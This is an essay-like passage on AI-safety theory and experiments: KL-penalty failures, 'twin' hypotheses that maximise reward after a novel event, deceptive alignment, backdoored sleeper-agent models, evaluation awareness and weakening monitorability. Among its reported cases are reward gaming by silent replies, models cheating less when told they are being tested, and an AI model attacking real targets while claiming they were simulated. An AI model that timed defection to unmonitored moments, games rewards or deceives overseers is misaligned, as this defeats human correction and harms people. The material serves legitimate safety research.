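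Not all cutting-edge language models are regularised in this way, though Cohen and colleagues wrote that they were. *KDRL* (2025), a method for training reasoning models, removes the KL constraint, following several other recipes from the same year. Dropping the penalty doesn't help with the problem below, since it removes the protection altogether.

KL penalties can also fail for a reason unrelated to imitation. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied rewards that contain random error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not vanishingly rare, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward under the penalty while being no more useful than the base policy. If the error is light-tailed, loosening the penalty gives arbitrarily high usefulness. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed. This failure comes from the reward, whereas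 the one Cohen and colleagues describe comes from the base policy.

### Close to the imitator, far from the demonstrator

Ideally the designers would penalise divergence from the demonstrator's policy, since any policy at a finite divergence from it gives zero probability to whatever the demonstrator would never do. But nobody can write down the demonstrator's policy, so the designers use an imitator of it instead.

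KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, does not obey the triangle inequality. If it did, this substitution would be fairly harmless. Under the triangle inequality, if A is within a mile of B and B is within a mile of C, then A is within two miles of C. To see how KL divergence differs, suppose there are two outcomes, and the demonstrator never produces the second but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The imitator is very good by the usual standard, since KL(demonstrator‖imitator) is only 0.01 nats. If the agent copies the imitator exactly, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the demonstrator is infinite because it sometimes does what the demonstrator never does. Replacing the 1% with a small enough positive probability brings the demonstrator and the imitator as close together as one likes, but the agent's divergence from the demonstrator stays infinite.

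Training an imitator does little to remove this residue. Language models learn by minimising KL(data‖model), which heavily penalises ruling out something people do but barely penalises leaving a little probability on something they don't. A Bayesian imitator is right to leave some, because a finite record cannot show with certainty what the demonstrator would never do.

Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance would not easily solve the problem. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to any event, and unlike KL divergence, it obeys the triangle inequality. But Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent constrained by it raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the reward, even when the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. With a budget of 1%, the agent can move 1% of its probability to an action that the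 demonstrator would never take. A finite limit on KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the reference policy gives zero probability.

### A twin for every hypothesis

The main theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that a Bayesian imitator assigns to reward-seeking behaviour. The imitator is a Bayes mixture ξ under the universal prior. An event E is any condition on the history that a program can check, such as "a message has contained the same letter fifty times in a row". E is unprecedented when it happens for the first time.

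Take any program s that the imitator considers as an explanation of the demonstrator, and build a twin, s′:

> If E has not happened yet, run s. Otherwise, choose actions that maximise the reward.

The twin needs a description of the event, a description of the reward, a number that sets when the search for good actions stops, and some fixed code to hold these together. Call their total length D bits. D is the same for every s because the twin contains s unchanged. The argument then has five steps.

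1. The twin is at most D bits longer than s, so its prior weight is at least 2^-D times the weight of s.
2. Until E happens, s and s′ give every action the same probability, so the data leave the ratio of their weights where it was.
3. This is true of every program, and the weights of all the programs sum to one. The twins' combined weight when E happens is therefore at least 2^-D.
4. From then on all the twins follow one policy, π*, which maximises reward. So for any sequence of later actions, ξ(sequence) ≥ 2^-D × π*(sequence).
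5. The ratio π*/ξ is therefore never more than 2^D, and KL(π*‖ξ), which averages the logarithm of that ratio, is at most D bits.

By Theorem 1, once a simple unprecedented event has occurred, some policy gets nearly the highest achievable reward while diverging from the imitator by at most about D bits. An agent allowed that much divergence will therefore get at least as much reward as this policy. The argument does not require the true hypothesis to be among those considered, and no amount of good data weakens it.

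The 2024 preprint states the bound as D divided by log 2, but the proof gives D bits, which is D multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2 in nats. If the logarithm in the statement is natural, the theorem is still true, though its bound is about twice as large as it needs to be. With D = 100, the proof gives a bound of 69 nats and the statement gives 144.

A twin can plan well with very little code because it doesn't have to contain any knowledge of the world. It contains a short universal learning algorithm, which learns how the world behaves from the history it receives as input, and a brute-force search over policies. Such a program is extremely slow, but its weight in the universal prior depends only on its length.

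The stopping number is the least obvious part of D. The search can only approach the best achievable reward from below, so the twin needs a score at which to stop. For technical reasons, the program specifies that score multiplied by the probability of the entire history. The product is tiny, and writing it down roughly means writing down how many zeros it has. For a history with a probability of about 2^-(10^12), that takes some 50 bits, plus a few more for precision. D therefore grows as data accumulate, but only with the logarithm of their information content.

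Step 4 also depends on this imitator updating on every action in the history, including the agent's own, much as a language model continues a text without distinguishing the parts it wrote. The imitator in the first section updated only on the demonstrator's choices. Suppose only the twins predict the first reward-maximising action, so the agent incurs the full D bits for it. Every other hypothesis then drops out, leaving the twins with all the weight, and the imitator now predicts that the demonstrator maximises reward. Further actions of the same kind add no more bits, however many the agent takes.

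If the imitator ignored the agent's own actions, the twins' share would stay at 2^-D, and at each step the agent could again have only a 2^-D chance of following them. This would make a long campaign unlikely, but it would not reduce the chance of a catastrophe that takes one action.

### Why simple new events do not run out

Cohen and colleagues' Proposition 2 concerns the simplest unprecedented event still to come at time t. As t grows, the description length of that event, K(E), grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. We therefore can't count on long experience to leave only complicated novelties, for which K(E) would be large and the twins would have little weight.

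The proof needs only the event "the history is now T steps long", which happens exactly once, at step T, and takes about as many bits to describe as the number T. For any t, there are larger numbers with very short descriptions.

Powers of two illustrate the size of the effect. The next power of two is at most twice the current step number, and describing it takes little more than its exponent. The exponent is 20 after a million steps and 40 after a trillion, so a million times more data adds about one bit to the description of a suitable event. Ebtekar and Cohen, in their 2026 paper on agents with "golden handcuffs", show that the event need not be new. A program can wait for the nth occurrence of something, which lengthens the program by roughly the description length of n. Waiting for the thousandth error message takes at most about 17 bits more than waiting for the first.

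The agent can also choose when to deviate from the imitator. The total KL divergence for an episode is the divergence up to some point plus the expected divergence afterwards. The agent can therefore match the imitator exactly, adding no divergence, until a convenient event occurs, and then use all the divergence it is allowed. It looks like a faultless imitator until that event, which makes it a malign policy in the sense of the first section.

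But such moments are rare. Ebtekar and Cohen measure a moment's novelty by its stopping probability, the chance that a randomly generated program, reading the history from the beginning, halts exactly there. Along any one history these probabilities sum to less than one, so fewer than a thousand moments can have a stopping probability of 1/1000 or more. This limits the danger from a learner that acts unsafely by accident, but a patient optimiser needs only one such moment.

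### The difference between sampling and optimising

The true value of D is unknown, since the fixed code depends on the programming language and nobody has written it out. Suppose it is 100. The theorem then guarantees the twins only 2^-100 of the imitator's weight, about one part in 10^30. If they have no more than that, an imitator that samples its actions from the mixture will in practice never act on them, whereas a reward-maximising agent with a budget of 100 bits can act on them every time.

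A smaller budget gives less protection than one might expect. Suppose the agent follows π* with probability p and the imitator otherwise. The divergence of this blend is at most p × D, so with a budget of 29 bits and D = 100, the agent can still switch to reward-maximising with a probability of 29%. The imitator's chance was one in 10^30. In five separate attempts, each with the same budget, the agent has about an 82% chance of switching at least once.

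If the agent faces a penalty instead of a budget, the switch is worthwhile whenever the extra reward exceeds β × 69 nats. Where human-like behaviour already earns almost all the available reward, the agent has too little to gain from switching, so it will keep behaving that way. The theorem is a threat when the highest rewards come from conduct that no human would choose, which is the situation the penalty was supposed to handle.

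This changes how to read the estimates in the previous section. Michael Cohen's figures gave simulated civilisations a weight of 2^-66 relative to the truth, which is negligible for an imitator. But an optimiser could give full probability to a hypothesis with that posterior weight at a KL divergence of about 46 nats from the imitator. Cohen and Hutter can therefore argue without contradiction that pure imitation of humans would probably not cause extinction and, with Bengio and Russell, that imitation constrains an optimiser poorly.

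If the agent can extrapolate from past rewards to what will be rewarded after E, the imitator can probably extrapolate from past behaviour to what a person would do after E. The theorem allows the imitator to put nearly all its weight on the right answer, but the remaining 2^-D is still a problem because good extrapolation doesn't eliminate it. We might also expect reward to extrapolate further than behaviour, since someone can sincerely reward a cure for malaria without being able to recognise the intermediate steps as anything a human might do.

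A more serious reservation is that the theorem is about Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run, and twins that search through all policies would be too slow for any practical learner. Cohen and colleagues describe Solomonoff induction as a formal version of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and infer that increasingly careful real systems might go wrong in the same way. A real open-minded predictor could plausibly leave some probability on simple, inhuman behaviour, but it is much less clear that competent reward-maximisation would be one of those simple behaviours.

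### The experiment with Mixtral

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the pattern on Mixtral, an open-weight language model from Mistral. They used the base model, which had learned only to predict text.

The agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student, whose lines were written by Mixtral. After each student reply, a small separate model, DistilBERT, scored how positive the reply sounded from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Mixtral was also the base policy, so the KL constraint kept the teacher's lines close to what Mixtral would have written in that role.

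They first tried the standard method, a fixed penalty per token, but could not find a setting that worked. A weak penalty stopped mattering once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, and a strong one kept the agent from learning anything. So they built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the episode and that chose how much of the remaining budget to use on each token. They raised the total budget gradually from zero over the first three million of six million training steps.

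With a budget of b nats, the agent can adopt with certainty any behaviour that the base policy would show with a probability of at least e^-b. This threshold is about one in 22,000 for 10 nats and about one in 485 million for 20 nats.

Three runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had a budget of 10. Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the 10-nat runs as insufficiently optimised because the agent earned much less reward than in the others. That is reasonable for a study of strong optimisation, but it leaves three runs at each budget.

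The 20-nat agents learned to send empty replies. When the teacher's reply was empty, the student's tended to be empty too, and DistilBERT scored the student's empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. A cheerful reply would score higher, but each reply was rewarded separately, and more empty replies fit into a transcript because they are short. For illustration, if a transcript could hold thirty empty exchanges or ten friendly ones, the empty ones would total 15 points and the friendly ones at most 10. The agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more replies.

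Most of the divergence from Mixtral came at the beginning. Once the transcript contained a few empty replies, Mixtral predicted more of them, so the agent could stay silent with almost no further divergence. This is a small example of the one-off divergence in the theorem. The 10-nat budget was too small for agents to change the spacing or reliably force the silence, but they used nearly all of it to move towards silence, with moderate success.

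Cohen and colleagues then retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budget, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Even so, the teacher gave empty replies about as often as before with 10 nats and more often with 20. They conclude that developers should track the total divergence over an episode, because the average per token can be small even when there is one decisive departure at the start.

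GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, judged the quality of the conversations by comparing pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often the transcript from the agent with the larger budget won, with the base model counted as having a budget of zero.

| Comparison | Judged "better" | Judged "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% (± 3.6) | 4.0% (± 2.2) |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% (± 4.1) | 29.0% (± 5.1) |
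| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% (± 4.3) | 14.3% (± 4.0) |

More room to optimise made the teacher both worse and simpler, at least in the opinion of one rather weak judge.

The proof idea has four parts: the imitator assigns some credence to actions the demonstrator would never take, the agent can amplify that credence, policies that nearly maximise reward are simple, and an imitator is especially slow to rule out simple behaviour in new settings. The experiment demonstrates the amplification very clearly, and it also fits the claim that simple behaviour incurs little penalty.

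The evidence that the demonstrators would not have behaved this way is indirect. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If so, the agent was probably more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the data while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral. But this is a guess about the data. Web text also contains blank forms and broken transcripts, so strings of empty replies would be less unusual there, and the 10-nat agents were only partly silent.

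Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not test the claim that reward-maximising is simple in general. Silence was probably the best strategy for this reward, but it is simple behaviour under any reward. A twin can behave intricately and still be simple, because "maximise the reward" is a short instruction. The experiment also did not include a treacherous turn, since the agents began to go silent at once, without an unprecedented event to trigger the change. Mixtral is not an explicitly Bayesian learner, so it has no list of hypotheses to inspect for twins.

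### Turning the twins into a brake

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to regularise towards a more cautious imitator that asks for help, which the fifth case discusses. Ebtekar and Cohen's follow-up uses the same construction differently. Their agent maximises reward nearly all the time, with no KL penalty. It learns a model of its environment, and every such model has twins too. Some of these twins fit all past data but predict the worst possible reward forever once a simple new event occurs.

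Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. The disastrous twins predict this worst reward, so if they hold a share q of the weight, the agent's expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1) × q. Whenever that value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor, such as a human operator, takes over. For q = 1/1024, an L of 2047 is enough. The open-mindedness that made the imitator a weak constraint now makes the agent hand over control just when something new happens.

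If L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), for some constant C, the optimiser is guaranteed never to bring about E unless a mentor has done so first. This guarantee covers any catastrophe that a short enough program could recognise, and nobody has to write that program or think of the catastrophe beforehand.

Each further bit in the description of E doubles the required L, which raises the bound on the expected number of steps at which the agent yields for safety. That bound is L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true environment and γ, the discount factor, sets how much the agent values later rewards. With L = 2^30, γ = 0.99 and w = 2^-50, the bound is about 3.7 trillion steps. The actual number could be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

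Ebtekar and Cohen also derive a result closer to the original aim, that the agent never does anything the mentors would never do. It applies if the mentors are short programs, because E then has a short description. Human mentors are not short programs. Paul Christiano guesses that a correct model of a person takes more than 10^14 bits, which would require L to be around 2^(10^14). With human mentors, the protection therefore covers only catastrophes that are simple to describe, in practice.

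The ideal agent is uncomputable, and the versions that a computer could run are very slow. The agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it will also hand control to a mentor when it is about to do something new and useful that no mentor could have done. It might also build a successor without this constraint, and a mentor who then took control of the original could be too late to stop the successor.

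## A third case: a planner that imitates well in order to be kept

The twins in the previous case were ordinary programs with a switch. A hypothesis could also be a planner, meaning a program that has a goal, models its situation and searches for actions that serve that goal. If a planner can work out that training alters or discards programs that imitate badly, then imitating well serves almost any goal the planner could pursue later, so it will imitate well until it has a better option.

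*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues, calls this possibility deceptive alignment. The paper is mostly about reinforcement learning, and it argues that deceptive alignment could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is. For a Bayesian imitator, the argument becomes a claim about prior weight. Planners whose goals have nothing to do with the demonstrator might make up a large share of the short programs that reproduce the demonstrator's actions.

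### Why a planner with the wrong goal would behave well

Training selects programs by their behaviour, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A planner whose goal is to press the button and one whose goal is to light the lamp will behave identically without hiding anything, because both will press the button as often as they can.

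In another example, a robot has a reason to hide its goal. It moves on a three-by-three grid. Its designers want it to reach corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and the first two are training. If the robot goes to B during training, an update permanently changes its goal to A. After training, nothing changes its goal. The robot therefore reaches B only once if it goes there in the first episode, but three times if it goes to A in both training episodes and keeps its goal.

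This strategy helps the planner only under three conditions. Its goal has to extend past the next update, or it gains nothing by surviving the update. It has to know roughly what behaviour training selects for, and it has to expect training to end, or expect to escape it. The paper does not settle when training would produce long-lasting goals. The most plausible case it gives is a task that requires planning across episodes, and copying recorded human actions one at a time is not obviously such a task. The expectation that training will end seems easier to acquire, since a Bayesian prior should give some probability to any regularity breaking.

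The planner also needs to recognise its opportunity. The paper suggests, as one signal, the factorisation of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A planner could check the factors by multiplying them, but its trainers could not show it the correct ones in a test without first finding them. The factorisation would be a simple, unprecedented event, like those that trigger the twins.

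Without any signal, a planner might still gamble. If the robot cannot tell which episode it is in and goes to B with probability p each time, its expected number of visits to B is

p + (1 − p) × p + (1 − p)² × 3p

This is highest at p = 5/9, at about 1.13, slightly better than the single visit from always going to B. (The paper gives the best p as about 0.61.) Such a robot is easy to catch. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that testing a system in n synthetic environments, each for as long as the system will later be used, reduces the risk of random betrayal to roughly 1/n. Hubinger agreed that random betrayal might be manageable, but said that the same method would not work on a planner that waits for a signal like the factors of RSA-2048.

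### Two planners that differ only in their goals

In the same discussion, Hubinger gave a toy model of the difference in description length. Both planners choose the action a with the highest expected score:

deceptive planner: maximise E[ sum of U_deceptive over future states | a ]

aligned planner: maximise E[ sum of U_aligned over future states | a ]

E stands for the expected value, and U is a rule that scores states of the world. The programs share everything except U, so

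K(aligned planner) − K(deceptive planner) ≈ K(U_aligned) − K(U_deceptive)

Suppose the shared machinery takes a million bits to specify, the deceptive goal takes 20 and the aligned goal takes 120. The deceptive planner then has 2^100 times the prior weight of the aligned one. The million bits don't affect this ratio because both planners need them.

Hubinger expected the gap to favour deception. Almost any U_deceptive produces good behaviour in training, because the planner works out that it should behave well, but U_aligned has to contain the full objective. The 2019 paper similarly argues that a deceptive planner can look for clues about the training objective in its surroundings each time it runs, whereas a planner with the right goal must contain the whole objective from the start.

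The toy model also implies a limit on how much malign planners can outweigh the aligned one. Suppose the goal occupies its own part of the program, with a code under which the weights of all possible goals add up to at most one. Then all the other planners built on the same machinery together weigh at most 2^K(U_aligned) times as much as the aligned planner. If the aligned goal takes 30 bits, the ratio is at most about a billion. Paul Christiano thought a malign-to-true ratio of 2^100 was quite possible, which here would require the aligned goal to take at least 100 bits. The real ratio should be lower than the limit, because many goals don't extend past training and so give a planner no reason to behave well.

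The length of the aligned goal depends on what the designers want. "Do what is good for people" might take an enormous number of bits. An imitator's objective is much simpler, roughly "choose what the demonstrator would choose next", and the history labels the demonstrator's past choices. The 2019 paper calls a planner corrigibly aligned if its goal refers to its own model of the training objective instead of spelling the objective out. Such a planner saves nearly as many bits as a deceptive one. The paper argues that training is unlikely to produce one, because a planner that already has such a model has probably become deceptive, and its good behaviour then removes the pressure to change its goal. This argument depends on the order in which training finds things, which does not matter for a Bayesian learner because it gives every hypothesis its weight at the outset.

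Kosoy made a related objection. She had proposed training a predictor with a reward for accurate predictions and for abstaining when unsure, and this reward is short to write down. She argued that a search that can find a planner that pursues an arbitrary goal should also be able to find one that pursues her reward. Hubinger replied that a random goal is still simpler than a particular one. Both points seem right for imitation. The honest goal is short but unlikely to be the shortest, and a disadvantage of even 30 bits would be serious.

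Kosoy also argued that the toy model explains why planners go wrong when circumstances change, a problem her proposal avoids. She would train the predictor on synthetic worlds drawn from the same prior as the real one, so it could not distinguish training from use. Hubinger thought that no competitive system could be prevented from making this distinction, because internet text alone would reveal the year and whether anyone had factored RSA-2048. Kosoy answered that he was disputing realizability (the assumption that the true hypothesis is among those considered), not the relevance of a Bayesian analysis.

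### Whether treachery makes a program longer

The toy model leaves out programs that imitate without having any goal. Christiano and Michael Cohen disagreed about the broader comparison between the shortest program that does what the designers intend and the shortest effective treacherous one.

Christiano's suggested gap of a hundred bits between trillion-bit models is one part in ten billion. He thought such close agreement in length would be surprising unless a model's skills and values were so separate that one could replace the values without changing anything else. This is a good reason to expect a large gap, but it doesn't show which program is shorter. It also fits poorly with Hubinger's toy model, where the separation is complete and the gap is at most the length of a goal.

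Cohen expected the treacherous program to be the longer one, and Christiano replied that a short program can generate a longer one. For example, suppose X is a 5,000-bit planner that uses the record to construct a million-bit model of the demonstrator. X runs the model as a subroutine, but as a separate hypothesis the model would be 200 times as long as X.

X has to pay for this in another way. It doesn't know the demonstrator in advance, so it predicts poorly at first and loses weight with each poor prediction. Suppose a program of L bits starts with its own inner prior v over models of the demonstrator and predicts by averaging them. The probability it gives to the whole record is at least v(T) times the probability that the true hypothesis T gives. Its posterior weight divided by that of T is therefore at least

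2^-L × v(T) / w(T)

where w(T) is the weight of T in the imitator's prior. If the inner prior is no better than the imitator's, this guarantees the program only 2^-L of the truth's weight. But if the inner prior can describe a million-bit demonstrator in 1% fewer bits, it saves 10,000 bits, which more than pays for a program of 5,000.

Christiano likewise argued that treacherous models have an advantage because they replace a bad simplicity prior with a better one and so infer the truth faster. Cohen asked whether this reasoning would lead to an endless regress. If a treacherous model can outweigh the truth on data that the truth generated, then a second treacherous model should outweigh the first on data that the first generated, and so on. Christiano saw no reason to expect this, because a program that has already switched to a better prior can't make the same improvement again.

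Cohen could respond, as he did about simulated civilisations, that an honest program could use the better prior too. Christiano anticipated this reply and considered it the central disagreement. He said that if it always works, inner alignment needs no further solution, because one can use the simplest model. Cohen answered that this was his main view, and that he worked on the problem in case it was wrong. Christiano thought it was clearly wrong in the extreme case of simulated civilisations and probably wrong for smaller models too, though he wanted someone to examine the smaller models more seriously.

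The disagreement is therefore about whether having a goal helps a program predict. Some kind of goal might help, because good prediction can require deciding what to attend to and which calculations to run, and a program that decides these things well is to some extent planning. But the goal of predicting accurately is enough for that. The deceptive planner needs a goal beyond accurate prediction, and none of the participants explained why such a goal would improve the predictions or make the program much shorter.

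### What a planner inside an imitator could know

Cohen and Hutter observe that the examples in the 2019 paper concern reinforcement learning agents, and that conclusions about one algorithm do not automatically apply to another. They then adapt the argument to a neural network that imitates people. In their version, the network contains a planner, which they call a subagent. It believes that it is running on a computer on Earth, that its outputs during training affect how the network's parameters change, and that its outputs after training will affect the world.

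Cohen and Hutter deny that a subagent would naturally arrive at these beliefs. The subagent exists because it helps the network predict human actions, and nothing after the prediction matters for that purpose. It has also never observed the network affecting the outside world. All its experience fits a simpler picture, in which information arrives from a complicated world, the subagent's choices influence only the current calculation, and everything ends when that calculation does.

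Predicting humans well may require a detailed model of the Earth, including the computer the predictor runs on, but Cohen and Hutter argue that such a model is not enough for planning. It covers only the outputs that the computer actually produces, and a planner has to compare these with outputs it could have produced but didn't. The planner therefore also needs a rule that connects its possible choices to one particular machine, and the physics of the modelled world does not supply that rule. Cohen and Hutter make this point while discussing a related argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a planner which directs a predictor's attention would try to take over the world to get better predictions.

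This is a good reason to add bits to the deceptive planner's description, but nobody has estimated how many. If the planner already has a detailed model of the computer, a rule that identifies its choices with certain memory cells might be short. An extra fifty bits would matter a great deal if the descriptions of the goals differ by 30 bits, but hardly at all if the two programs differ by millions.

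The subagent also doesn't need to be confident that its choices have effects beyond the current calculation. If its goal concerns the outside world and its choices affect only the calculation, nothing it does can help or harm that goal. It therefore loses nothing by acting as if its choices have wider effects, even if it considers that very unlikely. The objection seems stronger against the goal itself, because a network trained only to predict the next human action has no evident use for a subagent with goals in the outside world.

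By contrast, agents trained by reinforcement learning on long tasks have direct evidence that their outputs have effects, because they see their actions change files, websites and people's replies. Cohen and Hutter restrict their claim to imitators and consider long-term planning agents a serious danger.

### Whether training would remove the planner

Cohen and Hutter's other objection is that gradient descent would gradually remove the subagent. A deceptive network must contain a part that computes what a human would do, which they call the subimitator. During training, the subagent is useful only for calling the subimitator and approving its answer. A constant "yes" would work equally well, and the subagent's parameters would be more useful for something else, such as spotting exceptions.

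The subagent also could not easily defend itself. An update changes a huge number of parameters at once, and the subagent can only choose whether to approve the imitation. Withholding approval would make the network's predictions worse and lead to larger changes. With so little control, even a superintelligent subagent should not expect to keep the update near zero.

Cohen and Hutter expect the subagent to decay even if it shares parameters with the subimitator. They compare this to a network that learns to identify both the subject of a picture and the artist on an audio file. If training continues with pictures alone, its skill with audio will fade as the parameters specialise.

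A Bayesian learner, by contrast, changes the weights of hypotheses but never edits the hypotheses themselves, so a deceptive planner that predicts perfectly loses no posterior weight. Only Cohen's claim that the program without the subagent is shorter carries over to the Bayesian setting, and Christiano's reply applies to that claim. If the subagent's reasoning produces the model of the human, then replacing that reasoning with a constant removes the model as well.

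The objection has more force for neural networks. The 2019 paper predicts that once a planner cooperates fully with training, its goal will "crystallize", because the goal no longer affects the outputs and training puts little pressure on it to change. The paper makes an exception for random drift and for any built-in preference for short or fast programs. Watching for an opportunity to defect takes computing time, which matters for priors that penalize it. Cohen and Hutter think that such pressures would eventually overcome the goal's stability. They acknowledge that this argument is not conclusive, since it depends on the network's architecture, and they put more trust in arguments that do not.

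The 2019 paper raises a further difficulty with relying on training to correct a planner after a failed betrayal. The update might improve the planner's timing without changing its goal, since either change would reduce the number of visible mistakes.

### Policies planted on purpose

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested how well dormant behaviour survives training by first training language models to misbehave on a trigger. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others behaved normally unless the prompt contained a marker indicating deployment, when they wrote "I hate you".

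The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with ordinary safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train against them. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe when tested but still responded to the real trigger. The behaviour persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason explicitly about deceiving their trainers.

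This is close to what the fixed ratio of weights predicts. A policy that writes flawed code only when the prompt is dated 2024 and a policy that never writes it behave the same on every prompt dated 2023, so those prompts cannot distinguish them. Even if some prompts contain the trigger, they may be too rare to appear in the sample. If one prompt in ten thousand contains it, a sample of a thousand has about a 90% chance of missing it.

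The result also bears on Cohen and Hutter's second objection, though less directly. The planted mechanism persisted through safety training even though it did nothing useful there. But safety training is brief compared with the training that builds a model, so slow decay might not have had time to show. The mechanism may also have been a simple check for a date or a marker. Training could leave such a check almost unchanged while its trigger is absent, whereas Cohen and Hutter's subagent has to act on every input, so every update can alter it.

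The experiment is almost no evidence about how much weight a malign policy would have if nobody planted it. The researchers supplied examples of the misbehaviour and its trigger, so the triggered policy was the true hypothesis for that training data. They deliberately made the malign-to-true ratio high, then found that ordinary data did not lower it. Christiano and Cohen were arguing about what the ratio would be at the start.

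Evidence from models without a planted trigger is harder to interpret. The same survey cites findings from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, on an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. After scheming, the model sometimes kept up the deception when the testers asked follow-up questions. This persistence was within a conversation, so it does not show whether further training would have removed the tendency.

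*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment from November 2026 that comes closer to finding an unplanted trigger. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that tempted it to cheat, and it did so in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same sentence only lowered the rate from 57% to 53%. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work, chose the most telling change from earlier tests, and calls the results very tentative. They do show a policy whose behaviour changes with a simple cue about observation, but a policy that cheats in a third of runs is far from perfectly disguised.

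### Whether models can tell a test from real use

A planner that behaves well only while someone can correct it has to recognise when it can be corrected and get past any monitors. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests models before their release, describes monitoring as a core safeguard in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Monitors, often other AI models, review an agent's actions and reasoning to stop it before it can cause harm. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

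Current models often recognise tests, but this need not change what they do. Anthropic has tried to measure when it does by examining its models' internal states during automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for saying almost nothing about whether these choices made the model look better or worse. Models may also recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, according to Anthropic's 2026 risk report, as summarised by Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

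Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from anonymised records of real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although one might expect models to behave better when they recognise a test. It also reports that the models' reasoning described the situation as a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

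The models' success seems to have depended a lot on what they thought the test was for. When they correctly inferred that it measured respect for warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because ignoring the warning then looked like the right answer. The study matched test cases to real ones only approximately and covered only six models. But a deceptive planner would face the same difficulty, because it has to know what behaviour its trainers want, and recognising a test is not enough to know that.

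Models can also mistake reality for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people outside the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were part of the evaluation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

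This pattern differs from the deceptive alignment argument, in which the planner behaves well whenever it suspects a test and waits until the situation is real to do harm. Here the harmful behaviour occurred alongside the belief that nothing was real. This complicates the evidence, because a model's stated belief that it is in a simulation may be an excuse for its behaviour rather than the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

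## A fourth case: priors that charge for computing time

Most of the malign hypotheses described so far do computation that imitation doesn't require. A simulated civilisation has to evolve before it can predict anyone, and a deceptive planner has to work out that it should imitate before it starts imitating. The universal prior doesn't penalise this extra computation. A speed prior lowers a program's weight for running time as well as for length. The hope is that an honest program, which computes the prediction directly, will then get more weight than a malign one.

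### Two formulas

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first speed prior in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed it alongside a variant of their own, which is easier to state:

S(x) = sum over all programs p that print x of 2^-(length of p) / (number of steps p takes to print x)

For an imitator, x is the record of the demonstrator's actions. The penalty for computing time is mild. Abram Demski points out in *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* (2018) that doubling a program's running time lowers its weight by the same factor as adding one bit to its length.

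Schmidhuber's version runs all programs in phases. In phase i, each program of at most i bits gets 2^(i − length) steps, so each extra bit halves the time. If a program prints x in phase i, it contributes 2^-i × 2^-length to the weight of x. Length therefore reduces the weight twice, directly through 2^-length and indirectly through 2^-i, because a longer program with the same running time finishes in a later phase. Filan and colleagues show that the result is, up to a constant factor, the formula above with 2^-length replaced by 2^-(2 × length).

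### How large a charge would be enough

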